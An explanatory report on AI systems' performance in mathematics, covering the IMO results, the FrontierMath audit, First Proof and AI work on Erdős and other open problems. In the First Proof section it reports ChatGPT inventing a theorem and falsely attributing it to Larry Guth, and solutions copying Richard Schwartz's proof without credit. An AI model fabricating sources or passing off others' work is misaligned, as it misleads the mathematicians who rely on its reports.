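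A four-by-four grid shows where the saving comes from. Placing the gaps along the diagonal requires six tiles. Five are enough if the gaps are the second square of the first row, the fourth of the second, the first of the third and the third of the fourth. A two-by-two tile then fits in the middle, and four two-square tiles fill the rest of the border. Chen noticed that the best pattern for the full problem appears on the floor of Sunshine Coast airport, the airport closest to the exam.

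After finding the pattern, contestants must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. By Marcus's figures, six of the 630 students solved Problem 6 completely and another 55 earned some points. No AI system seems to have found even the correct number, 2,112, at the time. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company's model did recognise that it had no correct answer.

### Did the models show a new ability?

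Epoch AI argued that the gold-level scores gave little information about progress, mainly because of bad luck in which problems were set. Its analysis relied on Chen's difficulty scale for olympiad problems, on which 5 is very easy for an IMO problem and 50 is what he calls "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Epoch AI's view of the experimental models' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Struggled with the geometry, succeeded through algebra |
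| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through a laborious problem |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 contest had five problems with a difficulty rating of 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and one rated 50, a rating given to only two other problems in that period. It had no problems between those ratings, where AI had been making progress. In 2024, AlphaProof solved an IMO problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 on the American olympiad. Solving the five easier problems in 2025 could not show much beyond those results, and failing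 on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

Problem 3 is usually one of the hard ones, but this one was easier. It concerns functions on the positive whole numbers that satisfy a divisibility rule for every pair of numbers. Most contestants would try prime numbers in the rule and soon learn nearly everything they need. Chen started on it at five in the morning and had written a full solution by six. Chen normally feels lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours, and concluded that the jury had misjudged its difficulty and that the medal thresholds would be high.

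Epoch AI's case about the hardest problems AI could solve is convincing, but it depends on ratings of how hard problems are for people, which can be a poor guide to what is hard for AI. Problem 1 had the lowest rating of the six, yet every public model failed on it under MathArena's conditions, while one of them solved Problem 3, rated 25. The experimental models solved Problem 1, and the ratings do not capture this advance over the public models.

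Epoch AI accepted that the models had become more reliable. Each company could submit only one solution per problem, and its model solved five problems without a logical gap, which is a much stronger result than solving each occasionally. If successes were independent, a model with a 70% chance on each problem would solve all five about 17% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would do so 59% of the time. Two companies' models solved all five in the same week. Unannounced failures elsewhere could make that less impressive, but the best public model MathArena tested had fully solved only one of the five, with four attempts at each.

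A proof several pages long fails if any step fails, so reliability matters for it as it does for the long tasks at which Agent-1 does badly. But an IMO problem takes a strong student only an hour or two, which Riehl contrasted with research questions that can take nine years.

The surprise of insiders is the other evidence against Epoch AI's view. Brown wrote that people at a leading laboratory usually know what AI can do months before the public, but that this result came from recently developed techniques and surprised many researchers at OpenAI. He was promoting his own team's work, but his claim conflicts less with Epoch AI's analysis than it first appears to. Epoch AI assessed how hard the problems were, whereas OpenAI's researchers were surprised that a general model had learned to write rigorous proofs so soon, by a method that few people outside the team had seen work.

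### A bet on gold

Forecasters had once thought an AI gold medal unlikely by 2025. The best-known forecast is a public bet between Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful, and they had trouble finding near-term events on which their predictions differed, but the IMO was one.

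In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn gold at an IMO between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally Problem 6, at one of those contests.

The stake was "epistemic credit", meaning how much observers should trust each forecaster. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would earn him one bit of credit, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's. No gold would have earned Christiano only about an eighth of a bit, because the probabilities they had given that outcome, 92% and 84%, were close. Christiano thought a much smaller adjustment would be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

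Christiano lost his bet on AI winning gold, and confirmed it after the 2025 results, but his reasoning held up well. He thought unusual, one-off combinatorics problems would stay very hard for machines. If an AI did win gold, he expected it to be in a year when most of the other problems happened to suit it, and he noted that four contests gave four chances of such a year. The 2025 results were close to this, including a combinatorics problem that no model solved, but he had underestimated how likely such an outcome was.

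He had also said in advance how losing would change his forecasts. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. If AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise both by less.

By 2025 the result was less surprising than these numbers suggest. In April 2024, a commenter under the bet already thought Yudkowsky was on track, after an AI system solved 27 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. Still, an online prediction market on the bet jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, so its traders had been uncertain about the medal until then.

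### Perfect scores in 2026

At the next IMO, in Shanghai in July 2026, AI systems solved all six problems. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported 42 points out of 42, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The organisers gave companies the problems only after the students had sat the exam. They also set a time limit for submissions and graded the solutions. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help during the test. Dolinar confirmed Huawei's score in a statement that the Chinese news site 中华网 published in *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026).

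The two systems were quite different. Huawei entered an agent built for contests that could use software for symbolic calculation and for drawing geometric figures (钟, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*). Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, used dots-note-3.0, the lightest of a family of three language models. The company reportedly planned to release the model openly (Richard Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

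An easy exam does not explain these scores, since only seven of the 666 students got full marks, much the same proportion as in 2025, when no model solved Problem 6. Other companies' models soon did as well as the first two. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and The Standard reported that all four scored 42.

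## Research-level mathematics tests

Unlike Olympiad problems, problems from mathematical research can occupy an expert for weeks. The best-known test of AI on such problems is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of several hundred already solved problems whose answers a computer can check. First Proof, which a group of mathematicians started in 2026, also uses solved problems, but only ten at a time, and experts read every proof.

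Scores on FrontierMath's main set rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025. Those scores were too low because many of the problems contained mistakes that Epoch AI did not find until 2026.

### How FrontierMath works

Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test and kept most of them unpublished so that models could not read the answers during training. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 of the 350 problems as samples and tests models on the rest.

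Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lets a model write Python programs and run them for up to 30 seconds each. The model can use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) on a problem, but must answer if it reaches 660,000. It submits its answer as a small Python function that returns a number, a formula or some other exact object. A program checks the result and gives one point if it is correct and none otherwise. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so guessing hardly ever works.

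The computer checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Jay Pantone, who wrote two Tier 4 problems, found that models had solved both with valid numerical shortcuts he had not intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Another problem writer thought models got his problem wrong because they assumed something plausible without trying to prove it. The answer check exposed the missing proof only because the assumption was false.

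### OpenAI's money and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 original problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see all the problems and all but about 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. The public learned of the funding around December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with an unusually high FrontierMath score. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have told contributors more.

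OpenAI has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions, which raises the worry that its models had an unfair advantage. Only Epoch AI has the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it has, its models should do better on those, but in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not.

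On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others, but chance could easily explain the gap. The comparison is also a weaker check for these tiers, since OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems and lacked only the solutions to 53. There is no sign that access raised the scores much, though a small advantage would be hard to detect with so few problems.

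### The scores of 2025

When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. In April 2026, the top model on DataLearnerAI's *FrontierMath*, a Chinese leaderboard, had a score of 39.6% on Tier 4, though the page still included the earlier figure.

OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two very different FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. When Epoch AI ran o3-mini itself, it got 11%. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone speaking for Epoch AI's tests suggested several possible explanations for the higher scores, including extra computation, tools and majority voting, and was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

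By October 2025, GPT-5 could solve 29% of the problems in a single run. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 38%, and in December OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2.

Some of this improvement was in reliability. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on the main set 32 times. It solved 46% of the problems at least once, but each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the one before. He then ran it 100 more times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them. Across all the models and runs Epoch AI had on file, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once.

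Burnham guessed that the models of the time could not solve more than 70% of the problems, however often they tried. His estimate allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, a figure he considered conservative. Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

Tier 4 was much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro set the record in autumn 2025 by solving 6 of 48 problems (13%), one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Over the following months, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

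### An audit finds errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath. After people checked the flags, the total rose to 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The initial estimate of the share with errors was 7%.

A model can lose a point for correct work if the problem or the answer key contains a mistake. One of the public sample problems was misstated, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. In January 2026, Epoch AI also found a fault in its grader that had kept five OpenAI model configurations from getting credit for a Tier 4 problem.

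The ranking of the models changed little after the audit, but scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On Tier 4, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, went from about 35% (roughly 17 of 48 problems) to about 73% (roughly 30 of 41). Epoch AI had corrected 12 Tier 4 problems, so GPT-5.5 would have reached about 29 by keeping its earlier points and solving all 12. The audit can therefore explain almost the whole increase, but only if GPT-5.5 could solve nearly all the corrected problems.

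| Model | Period | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Autumn 2025 | 13% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 19% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | 31% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 38% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | About 35% | About 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | – | 97.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | – | 100% |

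The models of 2025 gained much less from the corrections on Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies its figures from Epoch AI's data file, lists GPT-5 Pro at 19.5% (8 of 41) on the corrected problems. It had solved 7 of the original 48, counting the extra point from the January regrading. A wrong answer key lowers a model's score only if the model can solve the problem, and in 2025 hardly any model could solve Tier 4 problems.

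On Tiers 1 to 3, the original scores probably understated the 2025 models by more, since those models were already solving a good share of the problems. GPT-5.2 scored 40.3%, or about 117 of 290 problems. If a faulty problem could never earn a point, GPT-5.2 solved those 117 out of only about 166 sound problems, or 70%. That is the extreme case, because some faulty problems must have had a usable answer. The true figure for the end of 2025 should lie between 40% and 70%.

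The audit also changes the meaning of Burnham's plateau. He had found that 57% of the main set was solvable by some model on some run, and the audit left 57% of that set unchanged, though the exact match is probably a coincidence. Even so, many of the problems that looked out of reach in October 2025 must have been impossible to get right, so the plateau partly reflected Epoch AI's mistakes, not only a limit on AI.

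By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-6.1 Sol got a perfect score on Tier 4 less than a year after GPT-5 Pro set a record with 13%. The test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, but other models still score much lower. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 39%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 17.1%.

### Asking for proofs

Mathematicians publish proofs as well as answers. *IMProofBench* (2025) was one early test that asked models for proofs. Each problem's author marked the model's solution from zero to three. Models could use Python, algebra software and web search. GPT-5, the best of the ten models, completely solved 22% of the problems, not far below its FrontierMath score at the time.

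First Proof began with ten questions in February 2026. Each came up naturally in the research of one of the 11 organisers, who had a proof of about five pages or less and had never put it online (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Most were lemmas, the intermediate results that a longer proof relies on. The organisers published the questions, encrypted the answers and gave everyone a week to attempt them.

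The organisers' own trials are the best direct evidence of how well the public models of late 2025 could write research proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think had one attempt at each question and struggled with many of them. The organisers expected that a mathematician could have got better results by exchanging several messages with the models.

OpenAI did better with an unreleased model that was still in training. The company first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right, then withdrew one after experts reviewed it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses that staff helped the model by sometimes suggesting that it retry a promising strategy, asking it to clarify proofs after expert feedback, and choosing the best of several attempts for some problems.

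Together, AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but nobody formally graded the proofs and some were almost impossible to check. The organisers decided to run the next test themselves.

### The June 2026 results

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. They discarded candidates that the leading public models could solve using existing papers, and those models solved none of the final ten in 30-minute trials. This selection deliberately made the test harder than a random sample of research lemmas.

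Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one short prompt for each problem, and the other three were scaffolds that university teams had built around public models. Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. Thirty experts then graded the anonymous solutions, with at least two experts grading each one. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. A gap counted as minor if a referee would trust a competent specialist to fix it without checking the result.

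Solutions in the top two grades counted as passes. ProofCouncil, by a team mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed six problems and missed another because of errors on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a scaffold from UCLA each passed five, and a scaffold from Princeton, which had technical faults, passed one. Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems.

In Problem 3, for example, the systems had to consider a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A coin is tossed for each weight, and every coin lands heads with probability p. The weights whose coins land heads are added up, which gives a total that averages p. The systems had to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the total has at least probability p of being p or more.

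Many values of p fail for simple reasons. Two weights of ½ rule out every p between ½ and 1, because both coins must land heads, and the probability of that is p², which is less than p. Three weights of ⅓ rule out every p between ⅓ and ½. At p = 0.4, for example, at least two coins must land heads, and the probability of that is only 0.352.

The hard part is the range of p up to ⅓. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had a proof only for p up to 10^−46, which they got by noticing a link to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old and still only partly solved. ProofCouncil did not find this link, but it proved the inequality for p = 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and for a further family of values that seems to be new. The referees passed its proof. ChatGPT and the UCLA system each relied on two lemmas that were not in the published papers they cited, and one of the UCLA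 system's lemmas was false.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how well AI would do on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, and ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth estimated that he had spent about two weeks on Problem 4, at a third of his working time, and all four systems failed on it. ChatGPT invented a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's, and deduced the result from it.

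Referees found that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail and then rushed the difficult one. They also flagged missing or wrong citations in nine of ChatGPT's ten solutions. Several solutions to Problem 2 followed a recent proof by the mathematician Richard Schwartz without crediting him, in places line by line and with the same letters as labels. A journal would probably have rejected such a paper at once. First Proof passed these solutions because its rules put any comprehensible and correct proof in the top two grades, so its pass counts measure little besides correctness.

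At their best, the systems produced original proofs. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5, on an equation with random noise, took a different route from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The problem's contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve it. In another case, according to Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, a system carried out a strategy that the contributors had thought of but found too tedious (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

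### The October 2026 results

The third batch, in October, had ten new problems with known solutions of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks, so that submitting nothing would score better than submitting a wrong proof. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

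| System | Test | Problems correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | June | 6 (no output on one) | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | June | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | June | 1 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil | October | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | October | 4 | Not stated |
| Siege (Claude Opus 5.5) | October | 3 | Not stated |
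| Humanize (Kimi K3) | October | 0 | About $2,000 |

Every problem in the October batch was solved by at least one system. Siege, built on a Claude model, declined to answer five of the ten. ProofCouncil used GPT-6 Astra as its base model, so its two extra solutions came from the scaffold and from spending more than 50 times as much money. The organisers worry that mathematicians without large computing budgets will fall behind.

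Every proof that Kimi K3 submitted here through Humanize contained major errors, although the model had solved 39% of the corrected Tier 4, twice GPT-5 Pro's share. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. This was a single scaffold, which may have held back a decent model, but the result fits the warning from DeepSeek's researchers that a model can learn to find right answers without learning to prove them.

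Citations improved, but only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate ones, compared with 7 for ProofCouncil. The writing was still poor, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average mark for exposition.

### What the tests leave out

Proving a given statement is the last stage of research, and the easiest to test. Abouzaid and his co-organisers wrote in February that most of the important work lies in finding out what the question is and building a theory to answer it. Their example was Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes. The proof depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's equations for how such objects change. By June, the organisers still had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI could do work like Thurston's or Hamilton's.

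First Proof gives the AI the finished statement of each lemma, which means much of the thinking is already done. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover what a crucial lemma should say than to prove it.

A problem's inclusion in a test also implies that it has a solution and that the proof is short enough for referees to read in two days. Problem 2 in June even included the answer, √3, and required only a proof. A mathematician working on an open problem does not know whether the statement is true, or whether anyone has the tools to prove it. AI did far worse on open problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, which set records on both parts of FrontierMath, solved none in Epoch AI's separate collection.

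## Unsolved mathematical problems

In 2025, AI systems made progress on open problems mostly by searching for better constructions or for published proofs that others had overlooked. By the end of 2026, they had helped settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics. How impressive the results look depends partly on the number of failed attempts, which companies rarely publish.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

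AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for mathematical objects by improving the programs that construct them. For example, the task might be to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A person supplies a simple starting program and a scoring program, which adds up the radii and rejects any arrangement with overlaps. Gemini reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then includes the most promising ones in later prompts. Bad suggestions do little harm because they score poorly and are dropped.

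AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications of single numbers when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two matrix of blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

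The saving grows with the size of the grid, because each entry can itself be a smaller grid. With 49 multiplications, the work for an n-by-n grid grows roughly as n^2.807, and with 48, as about n^2.792. Mathematicians already had methods with exponents below 2.4, though these are impractical, so AlphaEvolve's result matters more for ending a 56-year-old record than for making multiplication faster.

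Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. AlphaEvolve also made a small but direct contribution to AI development by making one piece of the code that trains Gemini run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, published a larger trial with two DeepMind researchers in November 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but his team needed only a day or two for each, without being experts in many of the fields. They also found that AlphaEvolve did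 better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", though they don't know why.

AlphaEvolve needs a score that rises as the answer gets better. Most open problems ask for a proof that covers every case, and a proof with one wrong step can't be scored as slightly worse than a correct one. But the objects AlphaEvolve constructs can still lead people to a theorem. In October 2025, five mathematicians used it to search for ways of shuffling a deck of cards that made a certain measure of complexity very large. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program it produced became much shorter, about five lines, when the number of cards was a power of two. By working out what those lines did, the group discovered high-dimensional cubes in a structure that mathematicians had studied for 50 years. AlphaEvolve had built the cubes without being asked to, but the mathematicians had to recognise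 them.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions and offered cash prizes for some of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started erdosproblems.com to track the questions. Bloom marks a problem as open if he knows of no solution, but one may already exist, since Erdős scattered his questions over more than 1,000 papers and later authors sometimes answered one without mentioning him.

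In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote online that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a serious misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems, and the site listed them as open only because he had not seen those papers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had publicised the searches, accepted that the model had found only published solutions but argued that this was still a real help to mathematicians.

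Bubeck had a point that the searches were useful. A solution may use different vocabulary from the question, or appear as a side remark in a paper on another subject, and an ordinary search engine will miss it. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT finds connections that Google Scholar can't. Weil's post was wrong about the kind of ability the searches showed, because finding ten forgotten papers is very weak evidence that a model could have written any of them.

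Two amateurs made the same mistake a few weeks later. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and suggested it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports the episode and adds that Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

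### Searching, guiding and proving alone

After the confusion of late 2025, when people used "solved" for several kinds of AI contributions, Tao began a public log of AI work on the Erdős problems. It lists literature searches separately from proofs, and proofs that AI wrote alone separately from those it wrote with people. It also has a category for AI proofs that seemed new until someone found an earlier one.

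In a literature search, the AI finds an answer that already exists. Google DeepMind's first large study of the site, in January 2026, was mostly literature search. A team of 24 used Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open. Gemini solved four and found existing solutions to nine more.

In a guided proof, a person chooses the problem, judges each attempt and decides what to try next. Ernest Ryu, a UCLA mathematician, worked this way on a question from 1983 about Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the minimum of a function. The method takes longer steps if its earlier steps were long, and nobody had proved that it always converges instead of overshooting for ever. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful pieces. He checked each one and put the correct parts into a new prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours' work over three days, and the full result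 a few days later. Ryu thought the result would have merited publication in a top optimisation journal even if no AI had been involved. OpenAI later hired him.

By early January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, on when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Barreto had another AI system, Harmonic's Aristotle, check the proof formally. GPT-5.2 Pro did not work unaided, because Barreto and Price did more than state the problem. They had learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it the problem was open, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Price also gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise, and repeated this until the proof seemed to hold.

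The boundaries are unclear even to experts. A model may combine two published theorems in a way that nobody had tried, which is also how people solve many problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom and Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski warn that a small change to an existing method can solve a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones.

### Open problems that a computer can check

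Epoch AI wanted a test on which a company could not mistake finding an existing solution for making a discovery. In early 2026, it released the first version of its FrontierMath: Open Problems collection, with 14 questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The mathematicians who contributed the questions rated the importance of a solution from moderately interesting to a breakthrough. They guessed that the best-qualified person would need between one week and ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving one.

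The answer to each question is something a program can check. One problem from Epoch AI is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. The two-row version is easy, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 1 − 1 = 0. Nobody has found a 668-row grid, although a computer could check one almost instantly because it would have only 222,778 pairs of rows to compare.

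At first, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier versions of the problems with known answers, but they did poorly on the real ones. They often tried brute-force optimisation where a new idea was probably necessary, or gave up after recognising that the problem was open. Barreto and Price had also seen models give up on open problems. An AI system first solved one of the problems in the collection in March 2026.

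Epoch AI opened a larger version in July. It runs each model four times on every problem and counts a solution only after a mathematician confirms it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Epoch AI removed two problems that month because their checking programs might not have recognised a correct solution, and it estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems may have no solution of the required form. The format also excludes most of mathematics, because a typical conjecture requires a general proof rather than a single object that a program can check.

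### From obscure problems to famous ones

The first Erdős problems that AI solved had previously attracted little attention. In Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview from early 2026, Tao said that AI had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems on the Erdős problems site, and that almost none of the 50 had any literature. Erdős had mentioned each question once or twice, and the solution typically combined an obscure technique with a known result. Tao also thought the easy problems had run out. He knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem on the site at once, which had turned up only minor observations and old papers.

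On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős knew of arrangements that did slightly better and conjectured that none could do much better. OpenAI's model found arrangements that do, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

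Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, and many had worked on it. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, without hesitation. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's earlier claim seven months before, was one of nine mathematicians who commented on the proof in a companion paper. Within weeks, people had improved on the result, and Bloom and three others had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

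Larger results followed through the summer. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed, and said Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, included solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. The model that found the solutions also helped people prepare the manuscripts, then wrote formal versions of the proofs.

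In September, a stronger OpenAI model produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions arose over unpublished work by outside mathematicians. The Erdős searches had already raised the question of how much of a proof existed in earlier work, but it is harder to answer here because nobody can look up unpublished work.

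### Failures that nobody announces

Tao summed up the problem with such announcements in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A company that reports ten solutions may have tried 12 problems or 12,000. Tao also complained that companies often leave out the cost, the help people gave and how much a model could have taken from earlier papers.

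OpenAI put the total cost of the computation behind its August results, solutions to ten open mathematics problems, at about $2,000, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. If there were hundreds, the true cost per solution was much higher.

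Tao told Patel that when researchers counted the failures, AI tools had solved about 1% or 2% of the problems they attempted. He expected the same pattern with more prestigious problems. An AI would solve a few by luck, the news would spread, and mathematicians who tried the same tool on their own favourite problem would usually be disappointed.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, was designed to supply the missing count of problems attempted. Bloom chose 68 statements he considered both important and difficult from the problems still open in August, about a tenth of the total. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours, and no human help or internet access.

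Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved Problem 1 during the main run, but the attempt cost $405, so it did not count towards the score.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In these examples, where n is 4, the fractions are 8/16 and 7/16, and the best earlier constructions had reached about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

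Epoch AI then repeated many of the attempts, some with larger budgets. The results show that luck was only part of the story.

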